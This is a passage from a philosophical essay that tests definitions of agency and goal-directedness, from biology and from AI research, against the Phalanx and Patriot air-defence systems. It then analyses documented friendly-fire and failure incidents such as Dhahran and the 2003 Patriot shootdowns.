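The first clause of the full definition requires a self-maintaining organisation. The second requires that organisation to modulate its interaction with the environment, as the diver does by jumping, and to do so adaptively, which means that the change "contributes to the maintenance of some of the processes" that make up the system.

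Barandiaran and colleagues also advise modellers not to count a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for instance by optimising an externally fixed function. An agent must benefit or suffer from what it does, in a way that affects whether it can carry on.

This seems to exclude Phalanx, because people set the tests it applies. However, the gun is aboard the ship it defends, so it also protects itself.

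### When the weapon defends itself

Early feedback machines did not depend for their existence on what they regulated. The cybernetician Ross Ashby compared the way a body keeps itself alive with keeping a ship's dial readings within a certain range. Nahas objects that keeping the dials in range has nothing to do with whether the ship continues to exist. The same is true of a thermostat, which would still work if the house were cold.

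This objection is harder to make against Phalanx. A missile that sinks the ship also sinks the gun, and one that strikes far from the mount may still cut off the gun's electricity and cooling water. When the gun destroys the missile, its radars, computer and motors keep running. Opening fire was also the strongest example of the gun modulating its interaction with the missile. This modulation therefore helps maintain processes inside the gun, as the second clause requires.

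Patriot is a more direct case because it can fire on anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar signals and may be targeting its own radar. If it intercepts such a missile, its radar can keep searching and tracking, which a hit would have prevented. Patriot also attracts these missiles by transmitting, much as an animal exposes itself to predators by going out to feed.

If a Phalanx mount or a Patriot battery were an individual in its own right, shooting down a missile that was about to destroy it would seem to meet the letter of the second clause. The clause requires only that the change depend on the system and help to maintain some of its processes. The system does not have to fire *in order to* survive, or have any record of what it needs.

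Very simple devices can do this. The relief valve on a steam boiler opens when the pressure rises too high, which prevents an explosion that would destroy the boiler and the valve. If the boiler were an individual, the valve's opening would be an adaptive modulation by the boiler. So the second clause excludes rather little by itself, and it is mainly the first that rules out boilers and guns.

Barandiaran and colleagues derive both individuality and normativity from the first clause. They argue that each way a network of mutually dependent processes can lose its organisation gives rise to a norm. A Phalanx has no such network, so no norm can arise in it. The gun's failure on normativity therefore follows from the earlier finding about individuality and is not additional evidence against its agency. An interceptor that did maintain itself would need to be reassessed on both points.

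The account can also be read more strictly. In its one-sentence definition, an agent regulates its interaction "according to the norms established by its own viability conditions", which are the conditions it needs to keep going. On the stricter reading, an agent must act *according to* a need, not just do something that happens to meet it. The table gives results for both readings, on the assumption that each system is an individual.

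| What happens | Does it help to maintain the system? | Does it depend on what the system needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx fires at a missile heading for its ship | Yes | No: it depends on the filter's three tests |
| Phalanx on a trailer fires at a shell heading for a distant barracks | No | No |
| Patriot fires at a missile homing on its radar | Yes | No: it depends on how the system or crew labels the track |
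| Patriot fires at a missile heading for a distant city | No | No |
| Relief valve opens | Yes | No: it depends on a spring that somebody adjusted |
| Bacterium swims towards food, guided by its metabolism | Yes | Yes |

The land version of Phalanx is the most instructive case because it separates the gun's task from its survival. At sea the two coincide, since the gun is bolted to the ship it protects. On land, the gun fires at shells that would hit sleeping soldiers half a kilometre away and leave the gun unharmed. It does so because its task is to protect the base, whereas a creature defending itself would ignore shells that could not reach it.

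The stricter reading gives the more natural verdict on all the machines in the table, but it also casts doubt on the agency of some organisms. *E. coli* finds sugar through a largely separate pathway that usually leads it to what it needs but does not respond to what it needs at the moment, so its swimming may not count as agency if every act must respond to a present need. If we drop that requirement, the naval Phalanx meets the second clause, and only the first clause rules it out as an agent.

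Both readings give a clearer result if we take the individual to be the whole ship with its crew. Shooting down the missile certainly helps to maintain that system, and sailors can change the mode and the speed limits as the ship's situation changes. The goal of protecting the ship then belongs to the system that does the firing, but within that system it is the crew who have the goal.

### Does it matter who chose the thresholds?

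A sceptic will object to talk of self-defence because other people decided when the gun should fire. General Dynamics and the Navy wanted to save ships, and they chose tests that would do so. The mount benefits as a lock does when it keeps out a burglar who would have smashed it.

The slow drone described earlier shows that the gun's settings have little to do with its survival. If the gun lets the drone reach the ship, it has worked correctly by the filter's standard but failed by the Navy's. It has also failed if the standard is its own survival. Of these standards, only the filter's affects what the gun does. If a sailor had entered a low enough minimum speed, the gun would have fired, even though the danger to it would have been the same.

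This is a strong argument that survival is not the norm by which a Phalanx operates, but it does not show that a norm from outside can never become a system's own. A sailor follows rules of engagement that someone else wrote, and we still consider the sailor an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly allow for norms that an individual has internalised, and their advice to modellers excludes systems that satisfy *only* imposed norms.

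The sailor has adopted the rules in a sense that the gun has not. A sailor who breaks them may face a court martial or a bad conscience, and either will affect what the sailor does next time. A Phalanx that shoots down a friendly aircraft has fewer rounds left but is otherwise the same machine with the same settings. The people responsible for it may change the settings afterwards, but then the failure has affected those people rather than the gun. A failure makes a large difference to the gun itself only if it destroys the gun.

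So if the gun has any norm besides those that people gave it, the norm must be its own continued existence. Organisms, as Jonas pointed out, need to act to keep existing, whereas a steel object keeps existing without doing anything. A Phalanx stored in a dry warehouse with its power off will probably outlast one on active service. The gun needs to act to preserve itself only while something is attacking it, and even then it acts the same way whether or not its own survival is at stake.

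### The objection from evolution

Natural selection favoured bacteria that swam towards sugar, and their descendants inherited the genes that set their thresholds for responding to it. If a Phalanx has no goal of its own because engineers set its thresholds, then a bacterium seems to have none, because evolution set its thresholds.

As Nahas recounts, Ernst Mayr argued in 1974 that behaviour in living things is goal-directed because a genetic program controls it. Natural selection shapes this program over many generations, and each organism follows it as it develops and behaves. A program also controls a Phalanx's behaviour, so on Mayr's definition that behaviour seems no less goal-directed than a bacterium's.

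One answer is that engineers have purposes and evolution does not. Nahas distinguishes extrinsic purpose, which a knife gets from the person who makes or uses it, from intrinsic purpose, which an organism has through its own activity. Extrinsic purpose always depends on someone who already has purposes. Natural selection has no intentions, so it cannot give organisms a purpose the way a maker gives one to a knife. The gun's goal therefore belongs to people in the Navy, while the bacterium's goal, if it belongs to anything, can only belong to the bacterium.

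The answer identifies a real difference, but the "if" is important. Showing that nobody else owns the bacterium's goal does not show that the bacterium does, because the goal might have no owner. A threshold also does not become a machine's own just because nobody chose it. If an electrical fault changed the minimum speed in a Phalanx to some arbitrary number, no engineer or sailor would have intended the new setting, but it would still be a fault rather than the gun's own norm.

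A better answer ignores a system's history. A cell needs sugar because of how its chemistry works now. If chemists could assemble an exact copy from bottled ingredients, the copy would have no evolutionary history, but without sugar it would starve as quickly as the original. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this, since they ask only whether the system, once it exists, maintains itself and has norms as a result. By this standard, whether a system evolved or was designed does not determine whether it has norms of its own.

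This answer lets the bacterium count as having its own goal, but anyone who accepts it can no longer argue that the gun's goal is not its own because engineers put it there, since the chemists' cell would have makers too. They have to argue instead from how the gun works today, because most of the time it would go on existing even if it did nothing.

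## Do formal definitions of agency give the same answer?

So far, our answer to whether a Phalanx has a goal of its own has depended on how we read a few ordinary words. A formal definition should leave less room for argument, because it replaces those words with a calculation or an experiment that anyone can repeat. AI researchers have proposed several such definitions since 2018. These definitions give different answers for the Phalanx, and some give more than one, depending on choices the user makes before applying them.

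### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a probability. They describe every system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. As an agent, it has a goal and usually picks the outputs that serve the goal best. An observer starts with even odds, watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

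$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

*M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability of the behaviour if the system had a goal, averaged over all the goals on the observer's list. *M<sub>d</sub>* is the same average for input-output rules. In the general version, a description that takes ℓ bits has a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible rules determined each move from the previous move and the cell in front. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it just turned at each wall, the odds favoured a device by a much wider margin. But the list of possible goals did not include avoiding walls, which helped produce that result.

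They treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "if it's cold, start heating" is about as long as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". A Phalanx's threat filter is also an input-output rule, and we can compare its length with that of the goal "protect the ship". All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the observer has logged 18 ordinary contacts, all missiles or departing aircraft, and each time the gun did what both the filter and the goal predicted. The gun then holds fire on a slow drone and shoots at a friendly aircraft, as the filter predicts but the goal does not. If each description assigns 95% probability to the action it predicts, each of these two contacts favours the filter by 19 to 1, and together they favour it by 361 to 1.

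The descriptions also differ in length. If the goal takes 20 bits and the filter, with its two speed limits, takes 30, the goal starts out favored by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1. For one version of the test, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on goals, because the length of the agent description leaves out the planning needed to get from the goal to the best action. The goal then counts as 40 bits, and the filter starts out favored by the same ratio.

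| What the observer has seen | Probability of "agent" if both are equally long | If the goal is 10 bits shorter | If the goal's penalty is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ordinary contacts | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The same, plus one slow drone and one friendly aircraft | 0.3% | 74% | Under 0.001% |
| The same, plus two of each | Under 0.001% | 0.8% | Under 0.001% |

The top row represents a crew that has seen only ordinary contacts. The gun's behaviour in those cases doesn't show whether it is an agent or a device, so the answer depends entirely on the penalty. In lower rows, the evidence gradually outweighs the penalty, and after four awkward contacts the gun looks like a device in every column.

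That result depends on having only one goal on the list. If we add the goal "destroy whatever approaches within the speed limits", the agent description predicts the responses to the drone and the friendly aircraft as accurately as the filter description does, so the choice between the two descriptions again depends on their length.

A purely reactive system can still count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network's rule is a vast list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is a short description of what it does. A Phalanx that ran on a neural network but behaved exactly as the current one does would be no closer to counting as an agent, because three short tests would still describe its behavior.

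### A goal for every machine

We can always add a goal that fits a system's behaviour better. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) represents a system's supposed beliefs and goal together as an imagined environment that sometimes signals success. We may treat the system as pursuing that goal if no other behaviour would make success more likely. The paper shows that every system meets this condition for some goal, though the goal may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible, no behaviour can do better than any other, so every system meets the condition.

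The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives a stronger result. A system is deterministic if and only if there is some goal for which its behaviour is the *only* best one. For a deterministic system, that goal can be to do exactly what the system does. The threat filter is deterministic, so such a goal exists for it. If the deliberate scatter of the rounds is truly random, no goal singles out the gun's behaviour as a whole, though randomness is a strange reason to deny that a weapon has a purpose.

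McGregor and colleagues doubt that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. They study only what it means to treat something *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether thermostats and guided torpedoes really are agents. If they are right, finding a goal that fits a Phalanx's behaviour is not evidence that the Phalanx has that goal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead starts with a stated goal and measures how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues that goal. Random behaviour scores lowest, and a system that always takes the uniquely best action scores highest. A Phalanx would score well for "destroy fast incoming objects" and less well for "protect the ship". Each score applies to the gun and one particular goal, so it does not establish whether the gun is an agent.

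Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores cannot be objective. One of their objections is that goals can always be specified more finely. If a gun shoots down a missile 1.2 km out, its goal might have been to destroy the missile, to destroy it at least a kilometre away, or to destroy it before it reached the next ship, and the engagement fits all three. They also object that the measure treats the surroundings as random, although other agents may be present. An enemy who learned the minimum target speed and sent only slower drones would lower the gun's score for protecting the ship without changing the gun itself.

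A system can also perform poorly because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and uses simpler subtasks to estimate those capabilities separately. Most of the language models in the study did not fully use their capabilities. On this definition, if a Phalanx does not fire at a slow drone it could hit, that failure counts against its having the goal of protecting the ship, because it left a capability unused. A failure caused by an empty ammunition drum does not count against it.

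Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) think that we have to examine a system's internal representations as well as its behaviour (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). They had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They then trained classifiers on the network's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's. The model's moves broadly agreed with that map.

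Engineers can inspect a Phalanx without such methods because they wrote its program. They would find tracks, speed limits and a ranking rule but, as far as the published descriptions show, no separate representation of the ship being safe. This supports the filter over the goal in the top row of the table, which behaviour alone could not do.

### Changing what the gun's actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agency by experiment rather than observation. Roughly, they call a system an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' test could misclassify the rock because it uses only a system's actual behaviour.

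Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and stepping left 30%. If experimenters make the mouse slip three-quarters of the time by making the ice more slippery, these figures swap and stepping left becomes better. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials has changed its policy because its steps now have different effects. Kenton and colleagues require the system to have some way of learning about the change, since even a person cannot adapt to an undetectable change.

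We can try the same thing on a Phalanx. Suppose a bent mounting makes the gun shoot consistently to the left, so that its rounds pass 4 metres from the missile. If each correction in closed-loop spotting removes a fraction *k* of this gap, *e*, then

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n$$

With *k* = 0.5, the gap shrinks from 4 metres to 2, then 1, then 0.5. The gun ends up aiming further right than it otherwise would have, which looks like adaptation.

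Whether this is adaptation depends on what we count as the decision. If the decision is where to aim in this engagement, the gun's policy has changed, because it now aims differently at the same missile. If each correction is a decision, the policy is still "remove half the measured gap". Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail in a model may affect whether it contains an agent.

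The answer is clearer if a wiring fault reverses every correction. The gap between the rounds and the missile then grows by half each time, from 4 metres to 6, then 9, then 13.5. Unless the designers have provided a check for this fault, the gun keeps moving its aim away from the missile. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, makes the same point with a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so the colder the room gets, the more the thermostat cools it.

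Levine also explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about systems that do well across many such changes. If the system's input identifies the change in force and the system always responds almost as well as possible, an observer who knows its goal can use its choices to work out an approximate causal model of the surroundings relevant to that goal. A Phalanx does well across only a narrow range of changes. Its corrections reflect one causal relation, between where the barrels point and where the rounds go.

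A second intervention shows that they do not reflect the rounds' effect on the target. Suppose an enemy introduces a missile so well armoured that the rounds no longer harm it. The radar shows the target still intact, so the computer keeps firing until the drum is empty or the missile hits. It would fire at the next armoured missile in the same way.

A rational defender with no better option might also keep firing. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent whose options are equally good sticks to its usual one, so the experiment counts against the gun being an agent only if wasting rounds leaves the ship worse off. It does if ordinary missiles may follow, because the drum holds only about three long bursts. A crew that noticed the problem would save the ammunition and put out decoys, and the Navy would order heavier rounds. People have already responded to a change of this kind by giving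 the land version of the gun self-destructing rounds.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar result for the thermostat. They count it as an agent only together with its creation process, because designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built it differently. The same goes for a program that stops learning after training. On this test, a Phalanx deciding whether to fire is an agent only when its designers are included. The larger system unsurprisingly passes, since the designers are people, and the result gives no reason to think that the gun contributes any agency.

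The test also gives different results for different bacteria. Suppose sugar no longer nourished them. A bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming would stop heading for sugar, because its metabolism would no longer benefit. *E. coli*, whose sensing pathway is largely separate from its metabolism, would probably keep swimming towards sugar, and only natural selection would eventually change that. If so, the test gives the same result for *E. coli* as for the gun, although biologists treat *E. coli* as a clear example of an agent.

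### Three frames for one gun

The uncertainty over whether spotting is adaptation came from the choice of variables. Abel and colleagues think every verdict about agency has this problem. They split one of the 2009 conditions, normativity, into having a goal and adapting to pursue it, and argue that each of the resulting four conditions depends on a prior choice. Together these choices make up a *reference frame*.

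For individuality, the choice is where to draw the boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of the person or as something outside. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program might include a whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the best policy can differ between the two.

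For the source of action, the choice is which causal variables to include, as with the bird and the falling wall.

Attributing a goal to a system requires some principle beyond fit with its behavior, such as simplicity or usefulness, to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Valuing all outcomes equally is consistent with any behavior, so it could be attributed to any machine.

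Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A fixed rule adapts if giving different outputs for different inputs is enough, but not if its response to the same input has to change.

Applied to Phalanx, the argument gives at least three plausible frames:

| Choice | Phalanx alone | Phalanx with its ship and crew | Phalanx with its designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inside the boundary? | Radars, computer and gun | Also the compass, generators and sailors | The gun, its engineers and its programmers |
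| What determines when it fires? | The computer, using settings from outside | The computer and the sailors who choose the mode and speed limits | The computer and the people who chose the tests |
| What is its goal? | Bringing rounds onto whatever passes the filter | Keeping the ship afloat | Making a gun that saves ships |
| What adapts, and how fast? | The aim, in seconds | The settings and tactics, in minutes or hours | The software and ammunition, in months or years |

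By a loose standard, each column describes an agent. The gun by itself qualifies only if we count corrections to its aim as adaptation and accept a goal that somebody else gave it. The other two qualify more easily because they include people. The choice of column also determines whether a compass error counts as the system's own mistake.

### Can a definition do without the observer?

Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a criterion of individuality that does not depend on an observer, because otherwise each observer would need another observer to distinguish it from its surroundings. Their 2009 account accepts that people can draw many boundaries, but holds that some systems also distinguish themselves from their surroundings, so Abel and colleagues do not refute it by showing that many boundaries are possible. To show that individuality itself depends on a frame of reference, they need a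 case in which the network of mutually dependent processes changes with our choices.

Frame-dependence matters most for ships and crews. Whether a ship's parts keep one another going depends on whether we list sailors or duties, and whether we consider one patrol or thirty years. The choice of frame matters less for a cell, because the membrane and the chemistry need each other on any reasonable list. It also matters much less for the gun mount, which has no such network however we list its parts, apart from the doubtful loop between a computer and its cooling.

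The argument about goals has a similar limit, because it relies on silly goals that somebody reads into behaviour. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that goal-directedness must not be reduced to a target that a designer assigns. As in the 2009 account, it arises from a precarious organisation. A broken thermostat has no such organisation, so on this view it has no goal, however well a goal fits its behaviour. The paper also denies that correcting disturbances is enough for agency in the strong sense, which requires the system to anticipate as well.

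Abel and colleagues could reply that this is another principle for choosing meaningful goals, and so another frame. But if adopting a definition counts as choosing a frame, then whether something is a missile is frame-dependent too. Their claim is more interesting when one definition gives two answers for the same machine, as happened with closed-loop spotting but not with the armoured missile.

Ohmura and colleagues want a formal definition that describes the mechanism inside an agent instead of an observer's predictions. They complain that predicting what a system does is different from explaining what causes it. Their model has two levels, each with its own law. Leaving out some inputs, the laws are:

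$$x_{t+1} = p\big(x_t,\ \varepsilon(c_t)\big)$$

$$c_{T+1} = P(c_T, w_T)$$

The lower level, *x*, consists of physical quantities, such as the strengths of connections in a brain, that determine certain functions. The higher level has a list of symbols, *c*, which specifies an equation the functions should satisfy. For example, the equation might require that applying two of the functions in either order gives the same result. The error, *ε*, measures how far the functions are from satisfying the equation, and feedback at the lower level reduces this error. The second law uses other conditions, *w*, to change the list, which gives the system a new equation to satisfy.

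Without the second law, the list would never change, and the lower level would determine everything that happened. The higher level would then be an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies events without affecting them. Ohmura and colleagues identify the second law with the "I" that starts an action.

A thermostat with a fixed setting has no second law. A Phalanx is harder to classify, because it reduces the gap between its rounds and a particular track, and its computer changes which track that is. A generous modeller could treat the track number as *c* and the ranking rule as *P*. Ohmura and colleagues also require targets to be relations rather than absolute values, and a gap of zero between rounds and missile is a relation. They would presumably reply that the gun only applies the same goal to a new object. But their equations do not define what makes a goal new, and Ohmura and colleagues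 admit that it is not yet fully clear how a system determines "meaningful" goals internally.

In this model, too, an observer has to draw the boundary between system and environment. Ohmura and colleagues take that boundary as given and set aside how a system determines its own. They count the individuality condition as met because the "I" is inside the system, but that explains only how an action might start within a boundary.

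### Empty or only relative?

Calling a Phalanx an agent can still mean something even if agency depends on a frame, as speed does. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second relative to the sea approaches a ship at 315 if the ship is steaming towards it at 15. Both figures are definite and equally correct, and anyone can convert one into the other.

Once we fix a frame for agency, meaning the system's boundary, the variables and the period, we can test experimentally whether the system adapts. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to how we choose to describe a system and over what length of time, so it compares systems only when those choices match. If we consider each weapon alone and for a few seconds, a Phalanx adjusts its aim and a land mine adjusts nothing. We can say this without deciding whether adjusting aim is enough for agency.

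Nobody has a rule for converting a verdict about the gun alone into one about the gun with its crew. Abel and colleagues admit that they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim, and they leave open how to choose between frames. Their best suggestion, taken from Dennett, is to prefer the frame that predicts or explains most.

Whether a Phalanx is an agent therefore depends on the frame, though less than it does for many other systems. Whether it adapts its aim, whose goal it pursues and whether a compass error is its own mistake all depend on the frame. But the result for the armoured missile is the same wherever we draw the boundary, provided no people are inside it, because the gun keeps firing in every case.

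## What do the accidents show?

The armoured missile, the slow drone and the friendly aircraft were invented examples, but real Phalanx guns and Patriot batteries have also missed targets and hit the wrong objects. Each accident lets us compare predictions based on the machine's goal (the intentional stance) with predictions based on its design. The comparison is easy to bias, because after an accident anyone can think of a false belief or an overlooked rule that explains it. A stance should get credit only if someone using it beforehand, with the information available then, would have expected the failure.

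### When Phalanx hit the wrong thing

On 13 October 1989, the crew of the American cargo ship *El Paso* were practising with their Phalanx against a target drone. The gun hit the drone, then fired again as the wreck fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

The gun's design explains this fairly well. The computer stops firing when the radar data fit a pattern of destruction, but the search radar keeps running, and a falling drone may still be approaching the ship fast enough to pass the threat filter. None of the filter's three tests checks what is behind the target. A technician who knew the tests could have foreseen both problems. Someone who reasoned from the goal of protecting the ship would have predicted wrongly, because a sensible defender would not shoot at wreckage with a friendly ship behind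 it.

The Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during a gunnery exercise on 4 June 1996. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx, which either locked on to the aircraft or followed the cable up to it. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was outside the engagement envelope.

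This accident closely resembles the invented case of the friendly aircraft. The officer needed to know that Phalanx cannot recognise a friendly plane. Without that knowledge, having a person order the gun to fire did not protect the aeroplane. Someone who thought of the gun as a participant in the exercise would have expected it to shoot at the target and spare the aeroplane.

During an Iraqi missile attack on 25 February 1991, the battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx was selecting targets automatically, and it aimed at the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit *Missouri*, which was between 3.7 and 5.6 km away, but injured no one. The gun is effective only to about 1.5 km, but its rounds can travel 5.5 km, so they can hit things outside the engagement envelope, which limits only what the gun shoots at.

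Chaff soon slows to the speed of the wind, so it ought to fail a minimum-speed test set for missiles. Perhaps the crew had set a low minimum, or the radar measured the cloud's speed wrongly. Nobody would have expected this shot from the three published tests alone. The intentional stance does no worse, since a defender who sees only by radar could also mistake chaff for a threat, but it gives no reason to expect that mistake on this occasion.

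Two other accidents had little to do with how the gun selects targets. In 1983, the frigate *Antrim*'s Phalanx destroyed a practice drone at close range, as it should have. Debris bounced off the sea, hit the ship and started a fire, killing a civilian instructor. Predicting this damage required the physical stance, because it depended on how wreckage skips over water. In 1994, sailors on the cruiser *Lake Erie* were testing the firing circuit in Pearl Harbor when the gun fired two rounds towards the hills. Nobody had carried out the required inspections properly, so the rounds had stayed unnoticed in the ammunition drive. Anyone who knew they were there could easily have predicted what the gun would do.

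### When Phalanx did not fire, and when it worked

An Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987. Both hit, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx on standby and its decoy launchers unarmed because they did not expect an attack from Iraq. Anyone who knew the Phalanx was on standby could have predicted that it would not fire, whereas attributing to it a desire to protect the ship would have led to the wrong prediction.

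The failure was therefore in the settings and in the crew's expectations that led to them. The captain normally avoided automatic mode because it could endanger friendly aircraft, and the *Yūgiri* accident later showed that this concern was sound.

On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen came within a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* in the Red Sea. The ship's Phalanx shot it down, the first time the gun had destroyed a Houthi missile, and nobody was hurt. Both stances predict that the gun will fire here, so the success doesn't help us choose between them.

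### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, the same day that *Jarrett* hit *Missouri*, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile struck an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the nearby air base but never fired. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, who examined the program itself, traced the failure to the way the computer handled time. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how the system was supposed to follow a Scud:

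1. The radar searches its whole beam and detects an object that looks like a Scud.
2. The computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It marks out a small region of sky there, called the range gate.
3. The system processes only radar returns from inside the gate. If the object is there, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud and keeps tracking it.

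The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict a position, the computer converted that count into seconds in registers that held only 24 bits. A tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as a third can't be written exactly in decimals, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks, and the error had grown to a third of a second.

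| Hours running | Error in the time | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.07 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 100 | 0.34 s | 687 m | 250% |

The first three columns are GAO's figures, and the last entry in the fourth column is a proportional extrapolation from GAO's percentages. The distances imply that the target was moving at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as about 1,700 metres a second, which would make the final shift closer to 575 metres. At either speed, the Scud was far outside the gate, since the system lost its target once the shift reached 50%.

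The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after eight hours. Programmers wrote a correction, which the Army released on 16 February. On 21 February, the Patriot office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it gave no limit in hours because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for that long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours by the time of the attack on 25 February, and the corrected software arrived there the next day.

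Someone predicting Patriot's behavior from the goal of defending the base, or from its designers' intentions, would have expected it to fire at the Scud at Dhahran. It did not fire, although nothing had broken and the computer carried out its program exactly. The program differed from the one the designers thought they had written, and only someone who knew about the difference could have predicted the failure.

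That knowledge could have been basic. If the gate shifts by 20% in eight hours, simple proportion gives 50% in 20 hours. An operator who knew that much, even without knowing anything about binary fractions, would have restarted the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

### Two aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it, but nobody died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, called the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

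According to the board, Patriot fired on friendly aircraft in two of the three incidents. An Army review likewise counted two mistaken engagements out of 11 by American units, or 18%. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an early summary of a television investigation, reported a higher count of three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses.

That review came from the Army Research Laboratory, where the engineering psychologist John Hawley had studied Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that the computer mislabelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot was permitted to fire in self-defence only at such missiles, so the battery was protecting its own radar when it killed two people. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* adds that the aircraft's transponder had failed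 to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shot.

Given that Patriot had labelled the Tornado as a missile coming for its radar, the intentional stance predicts the launch very well, because a defender who believed this would shoot. But the mistake was the label, and nobody could have predicted that by asking what a rational defender ought to believe about a Tornado. Hawley reports that operational tests had already revealed faults in how Patriot classified tracks. Someone who knew the test results could have expected a mistake of this kind, but not which aircraft would be misclassified.

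The loss of the F/A-18 involved more steps. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what followed. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired once a launcher was ready. Near the predicted interception point, the missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be there.

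A soldier told to get ready waits for the next order, but Patriot had no such step between readiness and firing. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. We can't tell whether the director thought of the machine as a kind of subordinate, but anyone who did would have expected it to wait for another order. Using the design stance, we can predict the launch from the mode and the launcher setting, but we could hardly have predicted which aircraft the missile would find.

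Hawley's two accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ on what the system was tracking. In 2007, he wrote that it had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he attributed the track to interference and the loss of the aircraft to bad luck. The first account describes a failure of identification, like the Tornado shootdown, while in the second the system had no real object to identify. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, so we should treat the sequence of orders and settings as better supported than the origin of the track.

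The board found three broader shortfalls. The coded "identification friend or foe" system, Mode IV, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. In 30 days, Patriot faced nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

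### When people made the judgement

The worst of these accidents did not involve automatic firing. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks objects and guides missiles at long range. The captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed the airliner was a fighter diving to attack. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's own recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily along a civilian route.

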